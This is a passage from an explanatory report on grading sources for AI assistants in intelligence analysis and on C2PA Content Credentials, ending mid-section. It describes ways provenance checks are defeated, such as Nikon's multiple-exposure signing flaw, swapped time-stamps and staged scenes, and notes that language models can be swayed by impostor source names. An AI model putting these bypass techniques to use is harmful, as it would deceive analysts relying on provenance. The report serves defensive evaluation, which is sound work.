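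Khan and colleagues also found that models' preference for a source depended on the subject, whereas the Admiralty Code gives a source one letter for every subject. Models chose a paper from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was health and 19% when it was computer vision. However, the form of the name mattered more than it should. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its name but only 53% under its X handle. Models tend to treat similar-looking names alike, and the researchers warn that an impostor could exploit this by picking a name close to a trusted one.

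A model's strong preference for a source can also outweigh better content. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models search the live web for products, hotels and scholarly papers. The study compared results that differed by one requirement, such as a hotel with everything the user asked for and another that lacked one item, and rotated the list order to rule out position as the explanation. When a model favoured the worse item's source, avoided the better item's source and picked only one of the two, it picked the worse item 68% of the time at the median. When the sources were reversed, the figure was 2%.

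The 68% figure concerns hotels and shouldn't be carried over to intelligence work. The risk is that a model will favor a vague report from a famous ministry over a precise one from an obscure provincial office. Larger and newer models may not fix this. Khan and colleagues found stronger preferences in larger models, and Song and colleagues found them in newer Qwen and Llama models.

Khan and colleagues instructed models to disregard the source, but this mostly failed to reduce their preference. Song and colleagues reduced the preference by filling in information that was missing from an item, and also with a prompt that countered the model's preconceptions about the source. Their explanation is that a model uses the source's reputation to fill gaps in the information it has been given. If they are right, giving models complete documents would help more than telling them to disregard the source.

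### Three ways to build grades in

Suppose an analyst asks whether a freighter unloaded at a certain port on 3 March, and the software retrieves five documents.

| Document | What it claims | Source's letter | Where the claim began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour log | Stayed at anchor | B | The harbour office |
| Pilot's phone call | Stayed at anchor | D | The pilot |
| Blog post | Unloaded | D | The blogger |
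| News site | Unloaded | C | The blog post |
| Trade newsletter | Unloaded | C | The blog post |

The easiest method is for the software to add a label with the source's name and grade before each passage it pastes into the model's input. The labels are also useful to the analyst, who can read them too. But the model has no fixed rule for how much weight to give a B, and it will weigh the label in ways like those seen in the experiments above.

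Instructions help a little. When Schuster and colleagues told their models to assess each source's credibility and not to let repetition sway them, repetition had less effect, but in most cases the change was not enough to restore the original ranking. In a preliminary experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model judged how trustworthy its documents were before rewriting its answers to a set of test questions, and its score rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

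Retraining worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a copy of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to answer questions with a repeated document the way the original answered them without the repetition. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repetition in conflicts between government and social media sources from 33.2 points to 7.2. The training used only newspapers and individuals as sources, so the improvement carried over to source types the model had not been trained on. However, the experiment covered only one small model and used invented facts.

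A second method acts earlier, when the software chooses which passages the model will see. The software can score how well each passage matches the question, then multiply that score by a weight for the source. If the blog post matches at 0.9 and has a weight of 0.3, it scores 0.27. A harbour log that matches at 0.7 and has a weight of 0.8 scores 0.56, so it is chosen first.

The drawback is that a true report from a poor source may never reach the model or the analyst. An F grade also has no sensible weight. A low weight would suppress most public material, where F6 is the most common grade, and a high one would admit material from anyone with a new website.

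In the third method, the model answers the question from each source's documents separately, and ordinary software weighs and combines the answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) uses a weighted vote, in which each source's answer counts in proportion to its estimated reliability. If all the weights are equal, this becomes a plain majority vote.

The freighter example shows why weights alone are not enough. The odds start even, and each document multiplies the odds in favour of its claim, as in the earlier arithmetic on circular reporting. For illustration, a B source multiplies them by 6, a C source by 3 and a D source by 1.5. Without grades, every document doubles them.

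| Method | For "unloaded" | For "stayed at anchor" | Probability that it unloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count documents equally | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 67% |
| Weight documents by grade | 1.5 × 3 × 3 = 13.5 | 6 × 1.5 = 9 | 60% |
| Weight by grade, one vote per origin | 1.5 | 6 × 1.5 = 9 | 14% |

Grades barely help in the second row because the blogger's claim also gets the higher grades of the two outlets that repeated it. In the third row, the software groups the three documents and gives the group the blogger's grade. If the news site had sent someone to the quay, its report would deserve to be counted separately.

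The weak point is tracing reports to their origins. Software can easily catch word-for-word copies, but paraphrases and translations are harder, and comparing texts won't reveal that a journalist and an agent spoke to the same ship's officer. Schuster and colleagues note that removing duplicates would have been simple in their artificial setting but not in a real system. Merging similar reports too readily also does harm, because two honest witnesses to one event may give nearly identical accounts.

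Somebody also has to supply the weights. The 2024 paper notes that estimating reliability usually takes human fact-checkers and a lot of labour, and gives this as the reason to automate it. An intelligence service already has letter grades for many of its sources. For the rest, an automatic score based on how often sources agree would give higher scores to sources that copy each other.

### When the AI's answer becomes a source

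Someone will eventually file an assistant's answer, and then it needs a grade too. Giving the model itself a letter grade would mislead readers, because the model has no direct access to what the reports describe. It rewrites what others reported, much as a translator does, so its answer should get no better grade than the reports behind it and can't count as confirmation of any of them. Readers can apply this rule only if they know which reports the answer is based on.

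A fluent summary hides the grades of its sources. As the model writes, it draws on its weights and all the passages in its input together, and the text doesn't show where each claim came from. One sentence can combine a date from an intercept, a cargo from a blog and a motive that appears in neither. A model can write citations, but it generates them the same way as the rest of the text, so someone has to check that each one supports its sentence.

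According to SC World, a cybersecurity trade publication, the analyst who wrote a judgement in an intelligence report used to be the person who had graded its sources, so a reviewer could ask her to show her work. An AI-generated report has the structure and careful wording of a finished assessment, but there is no such analyst to ask. A bibliography doesn't fix this, because it doesn't connect sources to particular judgements.

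The article proposes three entries that would let a reader check each claim. For the sentence "The ship probably stayed at anchor on 3 March" in the freighter report, they might look like this.

| Entry | What it might contain |
|---|---|
| Sources for this claim, with their grades when the report was written | Harbour log, B; pilot's phone call, D |
| Basis for the stated confidence | Two separate origins agree; there is no satellite image for that day |
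| Reported fact or inference | Inference; neither source watched the ship all day |

The record should keep the grade that applied at the time. If the service later learns that the harbour office works for an adversary, it can search for every sentence that relied on the log. A fourth entry, listing the alternative explanations the writer considered, is worth keeping for auditors. A reader can't use it as she uses the other three, because she can't tell whether it lists the right alternatives.

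Ordinary wording can easily blur the line between fact and inference. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024), written by a US government intelligence analyst during a fellowship at Harvard, gives the example of a surveillance team that sees a suspect run red lights and go the wrong way down a one-way street. A summary that says he drove "evasively" turns those observations into an interpretation. McMahon wants AI tools to quote the original wording, link to it so that an analyst can repeat the finding, and give the grounds for any interpretation separately.

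Directive 203 already requires analysts to draw this line, and its standards apply to any analytic product, including one that a model drafted. But McMahon pointed out in 2024 that the directive did not explicitly address the role of technology. He urged the agencies to update it and make clear that the human analyst remains responsible for the assessment.

Unlabelled AI text that goes back into the document store can do more damage than an ordinary copy. It was written to answer a question, so it will closely match the next question on the subject. Schuster and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models favoured text that another language model had generated.

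Suppose an assistant reads the blog post about the freighter and drafts a note saying that the ship unloaded. An officer files the note under the name of an office graded B. The software counts it as a new B source and multiplies the odds by 6, which raises the probability that the ship unloaded from 14% to 50%. If a second office asks its own assistant and files the result the same way, the probability rises to 86%, even though the blogger is still the only witness.

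If both notes had carried a label and a link to the blog post, the software could have put them in the blogger's group and left the estimate at 14%. But the label has to stay with the text. Anyone who copies the sentence into an email and files the email removes the label, probably without noticing.

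## How does a cryptographic provenance record work?

Cryptography can show a reader whether anyone has changed the label on an AI-written note, but it can't stop people from deleting the label. The main open standard for this, Content Credentials, attaches signed records to photographs and other files. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) develops it. The US National Security Agency's *Content Credentials* (2025), guidance written with the Australian, Canadian and British cyber agencies, says that the coalition formed in 2021 to unify two projects, one led by Adobe and the other by Microsoft and the BBC.

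### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change gives a different one. With SHA-256, a common method, the word "hello" gives a 64-character hash that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one. But an adversary who alters a file can calculate its new hash and replace the old one.

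Digital signatures prevent the swap. The signer has two matching keys, a private one that he keeps secret and a public one that anyone may have. His software uses the private key to calculate a signature from the message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. An adversary can still change the message, but can't sign the new version without the private key.

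The reader also needs to know whose public key it is. In a certificate, which is a small signed file, a company called a certificate authority states that a key belongs to a particular organisation or product. The reader's software holds a list of the authorities it accepts. Web browsers check websites with the same type of certificate (C2PA, 2025).

### One photograph, from camera to viewer

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of the freighter at anchor on 3 March, using a camera that supports Content Credentials. Under version 2.3 of the technical specification (C2PA, 2026), the camera first writes a set of statements about the picture, called assertions. These might include the camera's details, its GPS location and a thumbnail image. Every record must have a list of actions, such as "created", and a hash that ties the record to the file.

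The hash can't cover the whole file, because the record sits inside the file. So the camera sets aside space for the record, calculates the hash from everything else, and then writes the record into that space.

Next, the camera writes a claim, which lists the statements with a hash of each one, and signs it. The signature covers only the claim, but it protects the rest through the hashes. If someone changes the GPS location, that statement no longer matches its hash in the claim. If they then update the hash to match, the signature fails. If they change the picture, it no longer matches the hash in the record. The signature normally identifies the device or the company behind it, not the person who took the picture.

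A news agency then crops the picture in software that also supports the standard. The software checks the camera's record and notes the result. It writes a second record, which lists the crop, points to the camera's record as its "parent", and contains a new hash of the cropped file. The software signs this record with its own key, and the file now contains both records.

The agency may want to hide where the photographer was standing. The standard lets it remove the GPS location from the camera's record if the new record declares the removal. The agency may not remove the list of actions or the hash.

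When a reader opens the picture, the viewing software compares the file only with the hash in the newest record, because the cropped picture can't match the camera's hash. The reader depends on the editing software's signed account, and the camera's thumbnail if there is one, to know what happened between the two versions. Editing software that doesn't support the standard leaves either a record that no longer matches the file or no record. Someone can sign a fresh record later, but the history will have a gap.

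### What the viewer checks and reports

The specification calls the checking software a validator. This table gives its main checks, with the standard's own codes for the results.

| Check | Code if it passes | Code if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Are the listed statements unchanged? | `assertion.hashedURI.match` | `assertion.hashedURI.mismatch` |
| Does the signature fit the claim? | `claimSignature.validated` | `claimSignature.mismatch` |
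| Does the certificate trace back to an accepted authority? | `signingCredential.trusted` | `signingCredential.untrusted` |
| Was the certificate in date at signing? | `claimSignature.insideValidity` | `claimSignature.outsideValidity` |
| Had the authority withdrawn the certificate? | `signingCredential.ocsp.notRevoked` | `signingCredential.ocsp.revoked` |
| Is the earlier record unchanged since the edit? | `ingredient.manifest.validated` | `ingredient.manifest.mismatch` |
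| Does the file match the newest hash? | `assertion.dataHash.match` | `assertion.dataHash.mismatch` |

The standard has more than 70 failure codes, many of them for damaged or incomplete records. Another 15 codes are only informational and cover, for example, an earlier version of the file that had no record, an outdated hashing method, or a certificate whose status the validator couldn't check.

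The validator then sorts the record into one of three states. A Well-Formed record follows the standard's rules. A Valid record also has a sound signature, from a certificate that was in date and that the validator has not found to be withdrawn. A Trusted record is a Valid one whose certificate comes from an accepted authority. The validator can call the file itself valid only if the file also matches its hash.

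Ordinary users see less detail. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (July 2026) describes a public checking site with three results: Valid, Trusted, or no Content Credentials found. One library for developers reports Invalid, Valid or Trusted, but it may also report Invalid when checking is switched off, according to Docs.rs' *Enum ValidationState*. A government that connects such a library to an assistant should therefore store the detailed codes along with the one-word result.

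A Trusted result means that the record is intact and its signer is on a list, not that the caption is true. Even that may not be reliable for now, since a security study, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), advises against relying on the standard yet for uses such as journalism or legal evidence.

### Who may sign

Anyone can create a key pair and sign a file. According to NSA, early versions of the system trusted signers who had issued their own certificates. C2PA now publishes a Trust List of certificate authorities, and a record whose certificate comes from an authority outside the list can be Valid but not Trusted.

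A conformance programme decides who gets onto the list. It covers the authorities and the products that create or check records. Makers sign a legal agreement and submit evidence that they meet the requirements. The programme opened in June 2025, and by 14 May 2026 it had passed 54 products from 31 companies, according to C2PA's July guidance. More than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue. Other makers may still say their products follow the standard, so C2PA advises buyers to ask for a demonstration in their real workflow.

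Products also receive a security level. C2PA says the requirements cover how well a product protects its signing key, its data and the environment in which it creates records. When the authority issues a certificate, it examines the product's design and current condition and writes the level into the certificate. If someone breaks into the camera later, the level stays the same until the authority acts. A human source's letter grade can become outdated in the same way if the source is captured and the intelligence service hasn't noticed.

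A government can trust authorities beyond those C2PA chooses. Under the specification, validators should let users add their own authorities and may keep an "address book" of individual signers, which must start out empty. An intelligence service could therefore sign its own satellite images and check them internally.

Certificates expire, and without further evidence a record stops being valid when its certificate does. To prevent this, the signing software can ask a time-stamping authority, a separate service with its own trust list, to sign a statement that the record existed at a certain time. Validators then check whether the certificate was valid at that time instead of today. According to C2PA's implementation guidance, someone else can add a time-stamp later if the signer was offline, but only before the certificate expires.

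An authority can also revoke a certificate early, for example after a thief copies the key. The signing software should check with the authority whether the certificate has been revoked and store the result in the record. A validator can also check online. If it gets no reply, it issues only an informational code, and the standard's definitions still allow the record to be rated Trusted. On an air-gapped network, a record without a stored result could therefore pass even though the authority had revoked its certificate.

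### When the record goes missing

Social media platforms routinely resize or recompress pictures. C2PA says this often removes or corrupts the record, even when the picture looks the same. A screenshot is a new file, so it doesn't carry the original's record.

C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the record in an online repository and find it from the picture itself. Software can do this with a watermark, an identifying number hidden in the picture too faintly for people to notice. The watermark is meant to survive a screenshot, but it holds very little data, and people can sometimes remove or forge it. Software can also calculate a fingerprint from the visible content. Near-copies have similar fingerprints but completely different hashes, so the software can search the repository for the closest fingerprint. Because this match is approximate, C2PA recommends that a person review the result.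 A record with either kind of backup is called a Durable Content Credential.

The recovered record describes the original file, so the hash check will fail on the altered copy. Someone has to compare the copy with the original or its thumbnail by eye, and could miss a small change, such as a different name painted on the hull.

Looking up a record can also reveal to the repository's operator that someone is studying a particular picture. Independent operators run the repositories under their own policies. The risk exists whether the viewer's software sends the whole picture or reads the watermark locally and sends only the number. An air-gapped network can't look up a record unless it holds its own copy of the repository.

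### The joint guidance and the ISO draft

The four agencies mainly advise organisations to keep metadata (the descriptive information stored with a file) unaltered through intake, storage and distribution, including when files pass through suppliers. This is difficult in government because the security filters between networks often strip or convert files. The agencies also recommend storing original media securely, preferably in read-only form, and following the standard's development. Organisations should decide whether to attach records at capture, during editing or just before publication. For networks cut off from the internet, they may need to import the certificates of prominent publishers, as administrators of such networks already do to install software.

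NSA and its partners suggest that satellite imagery providers consider signing the media they control, and that archives and standards bodies could sign the data collections they publish. They recommend using Content Credentials alongside education, policy and the detection of fakes, because they do not think the credentials are enough alone.

The guidance also says that a missing record should not automatically make media less trustworthy, because people may leave it out for privacy or lack the technology to add it. C2PA's own guidance of July 2026 says to treat files with missing or invalid records cautiously. An assistant should treat missing and invalid records differently. A missing record is closer to an F in the Admiralty Code, while a failed hash check means the file has changed or the software has found the wrong record.

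In January 2025 the agencies expected the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to recognize the standard soon. ISO's *Authenticity of Information* listed it as draft international standard 22144, and ASIS&T's *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information* described a fast-track process in which a positive vote leads to publication. ISO does not seem to have published it yet. The German standards body's project page, DIN's *Authenticity of Information* (2025), first gave the same status, but DIN has since changed it to committee draft, an earlier stage, without giving a reason. The comment period for a companion draft for PDF files ended in August 2025, according to ISS's *Authenticity of information*, a page from Serbia's standards body.

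### Text, email and data feeds

Intelligence assistants mostly read text, the medium where signed records are weakest. The joint guidance calls images the most mature medium and text the least tested. Plain text is only a string of characters, with no separate place for a record like the one in a photograph's file. C2PA version 2.3 added support for plain-text documents, which can carry a record as invisible characters in the text. The record can also be kept in a separate file or repository. But most text that reaches an assistant, including web pages, cables, transcripts and the user's own question, still has no such record.

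Retrieval software gives the model only passages, but the hash covers the whole document, so a passage will fail the check. The software therefore has to check each document when it enters the store and attach the result to every passage. That result is an ordinary label, so it is only as secure as the store.

Older kinds of signature cover some of these inputs.

| Input | What can serve as the record | Where it falls short |
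|---|---|---|
| Email, signed by the sender's mail system | A DKIM signature, which shows that the named domain took responsibility for the message | Doesn't identify the person; often breaks when a mailing list edits the message |
| Email, signed by the sender | An S/MIME or PGP signature made with the sender's own key | Both sides need the right software and keys |
| News or data feed | A signature on each item | Many feeds rely only on an encrypted connection |
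| Dataset | A signed list of the hashes of its files | Doesn't cover an extract that someone makes later |

Provenance records cover email best, because large mail providers add and check DKIM signatures automatically. But text pasted from an email into a chatbot does not include the signature.

An encrypted connection to a news agency lets the receiving software confirm that it has reached the right server, but it leaves no signature on the items for anyone to check a month later. If the agency signs each item, that later check is possible. The American public warning system, for example, requires authorities to sign their alerts. The position reports that ships broadcast have no signature, which is one reason a crew can falsify them.

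For datasets, C2PA's specification has a type of statement that holds a hash of every file in a collection. The validator reports a failure if a listed file is missing or has changed. A publisher who updates a dataset every day has to sign a new list every day. The service that downloads the dataset should keep each list with its files so it can later show which version the assistant read.

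## What can a provenance record tell an intelligence service?

An analyst who receives a photograph of missiles on a pier wants to know whether the missiles were there, but a provenance record helps with narrower questions. According to TV Technology's *The AI Dilemma*, software that checks the record can't confirm that the signer's statements are accurate, or that nothing happened to the material before the first signature.

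The table sorts the claims an analyst might want to rely on when a photograph comes from outside the service and passes every check in the standard. "Established" means a false claim would make a check fail. "Asserted only" means the signer or a certificate authority states the claim, and the signature protects that statement from later changes but doesn't test whether it is true. "Untouched" means the record holds no evidence either way.

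| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The file has not changed since signing | Established | Any change breaks the hash, except in parts of the file that the signer left out of it |
| A certain company or person held the key | Asserted only | The signature shows which key signed. The authority states who received the certificate, but a thief's signature looks the same |
| A certain camera or program signed | Asserted only | The authority vouches for the product at the time it issues the certificate. Someone may since have broken into the device |
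| Time | Asserted only | The date comes from the device's clock. A trusted time-stamp adds evidence that the record existed by a certain moment |
| Place | Asserted only | The device records what its GPS receiver calculated, and false signals can mislead the receiver |
| Nobody staged the scene | Untouched | A real scene and a staged one produce the same kind of record |
| The caption is true | Untouched | Signing a caption fixes its wording and links it to a signer, and does no more |

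Even the "established" claim covers only the period since the newest signature. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes attackers who strip a record from a file and attach a new one with different statements. The altered file then matches its new record, so a match is of little use to the analyst until she knows who signed the record. Even then she may not know who took the picture. A Nikon camera can record the photographer's name, according to Nikon's manual, but the signature only protects the name from later changes.

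### A genuine photograph of a staged scene

A hostile service that wants another government to believe missiles are arriving at a port could park trucks with empty launch tubes on the pier and photograph them with an ordinary camera that supports Content Credentials. The camera adds the correct time and position and signs the picture. The analyst's software then finds a matching hash, a valid signature and a current certificate from an accepted authority. Every statement in the record is accurate, but the record doesn't show whether the tubes contain missiles.

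The hostile service could also invite a photographer from a respected news agency, who would take the same picture in good faith. The agency's signature would then make the scene even more credible.

Suppose that before the check, the analyst puts the chance of real missiles at 50%, of a staged scene at 30%, and of a generated or altered picture at 20%. If generated and altered pictures never pass, a pass eliminates that 20% and raises the other two chances in proportion.

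| Explanation | Before the check | After the picture passes |
|---|---|---|
| Real missiles | 50% | 62.5% |
| Staged scene | 30% | 37.5% |
| Generated or altered picture | 20% | 0% |

She is right to be more confident that the missiles are real, but she should also think it more likely that someone staged the scene. The odds between those two explanations remain 5 to 3, and nothing in the record can change them. To change them, she needs other evidence, such as a satellite image from the night before or a report from someone who saw the trucks being loaded.

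The gain also disappears if the hostile service knows she checks records, because it will then stage scenes instead of generating pictures. She should start with a 50% probability that the missiles are real and a 50% probability that the scene is staged, and a passed check doesn't change those probabilities.

An accurate record can also discredit a real photograph. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026), describes an attacker who takes a genuine camera image and makes one trivial edit with an AI tool. The tool correctly records that AI modified part of the picture, but crude viewing software labels the whole image as AI-made, and readers dismiss it. A government could quickly do this to a real photograph of its own troops that it wanted to deny. The report suggests showing readers the original thumbnail and the region that changed. An assistant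 that receives only a one-word label would have neither.

C2PA says its standard was never meant to certify truth. According to its explainer, Content Credentials do not indicate whether provenance data is true, and provenance alone cannot show whether content is accurate. The explainer says provenance should be used alongside fact-checking and forensic work.

That is a fair answer to the staged scene, and an analyst who treats a passed check as confirmation has misunderstood the standard. But the industry has helped cause the misunderstanding. The same explainer describes a badge which signals that a file is "authentic and intact", and *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* criticises promotional material for overstating what the technology delivers. The answer also doesn't address what C2PA does promise, such as detecting tampering.

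### Where the checks have failed

Nikon released version 2.00 of the software for its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025. The update included Nikon's first service for signing photographs, aimed mainly at media organisations and creators who need a high level of trust. Nikon confirmed a fault on 4 September and suspended the service the next day, but its notice didn't describe the problem. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) linked the fault to the camera's multiple exposure mode, which combines several frames into one picture. A photographer, Adam Horshack, had shown that the camera would sign a combined picture even if one of the frames came from outside the camera.

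Horshack then used AI to generate a picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). He converted it into Nikon's own file format, using a file from a second Z6III that couldn't sign. He then used the multiple exposure mode on his signing camera to produce an exact digital copy of the AI image with a valid record from a real Nikon.

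Nikon told customers that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch, and that the credentials on their existing photographs no longer counted as proof of provenance. Photographers who had done nothing wrong therefore lost the proof for their work, just as Horshack's pug image lost its credentials. Even after Nikon suspended the service, cameras that already held a certificate could go on signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service.

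Revocation worked only if the user's software checked for it, which the common checking tools did not do by default. When Horshack forced the check, his images failed as they should. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* dates the revocation to November 2025, later than PetaPixel's September report suggests. According to the paper, more than six months after the revocation, Adobe's inspection tool still marked a signed AI image from the camera as valid. Verifieddit, another tool that had passed C2PA's conformance programme, marked the same image as invalid. Neither tool showed the user that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

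The study's team included a researcher at the NSA, one of the agencies that recommend the standard. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* is still a preprint, but several of its findings are demonstrations that others can repeat:

- **Time.** Nothing in the signed data refers to the trusted time-stamp, so an attacker can remove it and attach another. An honest authority stamps only the current time, so the obvious abuse is to make an old picture look recent.
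- **Place.** Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores the GPS position in a part of the file that the hash leaves out. The team changed the position, and a conforming tool displayed the false one without a warning.
- **Age.** An image from an Arizona election office's pilot project passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed.
- **Certification.** C2PA's programme relies largely on what makers report about themselves, and sets no security requirements for checking tools.

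The study credits C2PA version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro with adopting some of its suggestions, but says version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of the remaining concerns. C2PA says trusted time-stamps let people validate a record indefinitely. However, the company behind Photo Mechanic, a program for press photographers, says most cameras that sign photos leave the time-stamp out (PetaPixel, *Photo Mechanic to Support C2PA, Giving Photographers Proof of Authorship*, 2026). Canon includes trusted time-stamps in the system for news organisations that it began rolling out in May (Canon, 2026).

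A service that connects an assistant to a checking tool should choose one that checks for revocation, and store the tool's name and version with each result. It should also recheck old images, because an image that passed last year may not pass now.

### How many images arrive with a record

IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, checks images from news sites for provenance records every month. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) found records in 0.54% of 7,350 images (about 40) in its run of 1 November 2026, which covered 477 sites in 122 countries. The share has grown quickly from 0.09% in May, although the earliest runs covered fewer publishers.

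IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports that in July, 15 of 6,845 images had a record. Thirteen records were valid, one file had changed after signing, and one certificate had expired. OpenAI had signed six of the images, IPTC itself four, Adobe three and Canva two. No camera maker had signed any. A record on an ordinary news page is therefore currently more likely to come from an AI or design tool than from a photographer's camera.

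These figures count only the signed data that reaches readers. Cameras embed more, but publishers and the delivery networks that speed up web pages remove much of it on the way. Fastly, which runs one such network, says in *AI Content Provenance is Gaining Momentum* that its image software strips embedded data by default to make files smaller, though customers can now choose to keep the provenance records.

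Social media platforms did worse in a small test. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had a record, and posted it on eight platforms, all of which removed the record. Only YouTube told users that the video wasn't real, in a description they had to click to see.

A platform can read a provenance record, label the post and then discard the record, so labelling has to be measured separately from whether records survive. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 AI-made images and videos on five platforms in its first audit and found correct labels on 169. In its second audit, which IPTC dates to March 2026, it posted more than 200 items. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of theirs, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105. TikTok has labelled over 3 billion items as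 AI-generated, according to C2PA (2026), but that total also includes labels based on watermarks and users' own declarations. None of these figures measures how often a genuine photograph keeps its record.

News agencies are still building the systems that would raise that number. Agence France-Presse tested signed photographs during the 2024 American election and expects to finish a working trial for video in early 2027, according to TV Technology's *AFP, Dalet To Collaborate On News Video Provenance, Authenticity*. The article also notes that the EU's AI Act requires marking only for generated content, so the law does nothing directly to get authentic photographs signed.

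### What a missing record means

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a record as evidence of provenance when present and "silent when absent". Bayes' rule shows why this is nearly true today but may not remain so.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a photograph is fake. It has no record. She should multiply her odds by the share of fakes that lack a record, divided by the share of honest images that lack one. To give the missing record as much weight as possible, assume that fakes never have a passing record, so the first share is 100%. If s is the share of honest images that reach her with a record, the calculation is:

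new odds = 1/4 × 1/(1 − s)

| Honest images that arrive with a record (s) | Odds multiplied by | Chance that an image without one is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.54%, as in IPTC's November sample | 1.005 | 20.1% |
| 50% | 2 | 33% |
| 90% | 10 | 71% |
| 99% | 100 | 96% |

At today's level of adoption, the missing record changes her estimate by a tenth of a percentage point. A missing record becomes strong evidence only when nearly every genuine image has a record.

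The share s should count only the honest pictures that arrive with their records intact. If cameras signed 90% of honest pictures but only 30% of those records survived transmission, s would be 27% and her estimate would rise only to 26%. The value of s also depends on the channel. A missing record would be alarming in a direct feed from an agency that signs everything but would mean almost nothing on a platform that strips every file, so an assistant should not apply one rule to all images. The service could measure s for each channel using images it already knows to be honest, and update it as adoption grows.

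Young and colleagues expect viewers to become more sceptical of unsigned media as provenance records spread, which would hurt people who can't sign. They want protection for genuine footage without records, such as a citizen's video of an atrocity. In its explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, and says it doesn't want a two-tier system. But if adoption gets high enough, two tiers will form anyway, because a larger share of the media left unsigned will be fake.

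Forgers will also adapt. Suppose 99% of genuine images arrive with a passing record, but forgers can get one for half their fakes by using stolen keys or flaws like Nikon's. A missing record is still strong evidence that an image is fake, but a passing record lowers the analyst's estimate that it is fake only from 20% to 11%.

### Collected material and the people behind it

Much of what an intelligence service collects has no signature to check. Intercepted calls, agents' notes and scans of stolen papers come from people who had no reason to sign them for the service, and files from before signing cameras existed will never have a camera's record. If an agent photographs a document with a signing phone, the record covers the photograph but doesn't show who wrote the document. Photographs on a seized phone may still have their original records, because they have not passed through a platform.

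A provenance record can endanger an agent. Masnick (2026) describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a documentary filmmaker wants to anonymously give reporters her footage of corporate wrongdoing. Her distribution partners require editing software that adds Content Credentials, and she entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. WITNESS worries that the footage could be traced to her. A record without a name can carry a similar risk. If a camera has its own certificate, a counter-intelligence officer with a leaked picture could look for the same certificate on holiday photographs posted online.

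A service can reduce the danger by checking the record when the picture arrives, locking the original away, and passing on a clean copy with its own signed note of the result. Analysts and allies then have to trust the office that did the check. They also lose a way to notice that two services hold the same agent's picture, and missing this is how circular reporting starts. If each service kept a hash of the original, they could compare hashes without showing each other the file, though this would catch only exact copies.

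Adversary states can also run their own signers. C2PA will admit to the Trust List any organisation whose certificate authority meets the published requirements. A state could set one up, or put pressure on a camera maker within its borders, and then sign a picture of a staged scene without breaking any rule. A service that runs its own checking software can keep a shorter list of authorities, but the state could still photograph the scene with a cheap camera from an accepted maker, since these are on sale everywhere.

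A video signed with a hostile defence ministry's known key is still useful, because the signature is strong evidence that the ministry released it in that exact form. The analyst learns what the ministry wants people to believe, which is worth knowing when impostors also publish videos in its name. However, the assistant must file the video as a statement by the ministry, not as an observation of events.

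### A service that signs its own sensor data

The case for provenance records is strongest when a service signs what its own sensors collect. For example, a reconnaissance satellite can sign each image with a key that never leaves a protected chip. The ground station then checks the signature, adds a time-stamp from the service's own time-stamping authority and signs again. Each program that crops, sharpens or maps the image adds its own record. The analyst's software and any AI assistant that reads the image accept it only if the whole chain of records passes verification, and send any image that fails to a person.

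The key, device, time and place were only assertions in the outside photograph's record. For an image from its own satellite, the service issued the key and built or bought the device. It can also check the time against its own clocks and calculate the place from the satellite's orbit. Outsiders would still have to take the service's word for all four, but the analyst works for the service that signed the record.

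The best published support for this is an analogy. Young and colleagues find that records are most reliable when one operator creates, signs and checks the media inside a well-protected data centre, with administrators who have strong reasons to run it honestly. When Microsoft generates and signs an image online, they say, it can also affirm that the statements in the record are accurate. They find records from equipment in other people's hands much less reliable, because the owner of an ordinary computer can replace any program on it, including the one that writes the records. An offline camera can't give high confidence unless its hardware has a protected area. By analogy, a satellite's records should be more reliable than a drone's, because an enemy can capture a drone more easily. The service would have to revoke a drone's key as soon as the drone went missing.

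Such a chain would stop several of the errors described earlier. An intruder in the image store could not swap a picture or alter its date without causing the signature check to fail. Software could compare the signed date with the question and warn that an image of a target was years old. This matters if outdated data did contribute to the strike in Minab. An assistant's interpretation of an image would have the assistant's signature instead of the satellite's, so later readers could tell that it was not a second observation.

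Signing would not help against decoys, which fool a service's own satellite as easily as a stranger's camera, or against an insider who can use the keys. Young and colleagues expect sophisticated attackers, including states, to be able to remove or undermine every method they studied. The most vulnerable points may be the security filters between networks. These filters convert files, which breaks their hashes, so each filter would have to check the incoming record and sign the converted file with its own key. An attacker who controlled one filter could then pass off any picture as the satellite's.

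## How are classified and open inputs kept apart when one model reads both?

A government assistant is most useful when it can compare an intercept with a news report, but the service using it has to keep the intercept from leaking and keep errors in the news report out of its own files. Researchers working for the US Air Force wrote rules for both problems in the 1970s, and designers of AI systems still use them.

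### Two rule sets that point in opposite directions

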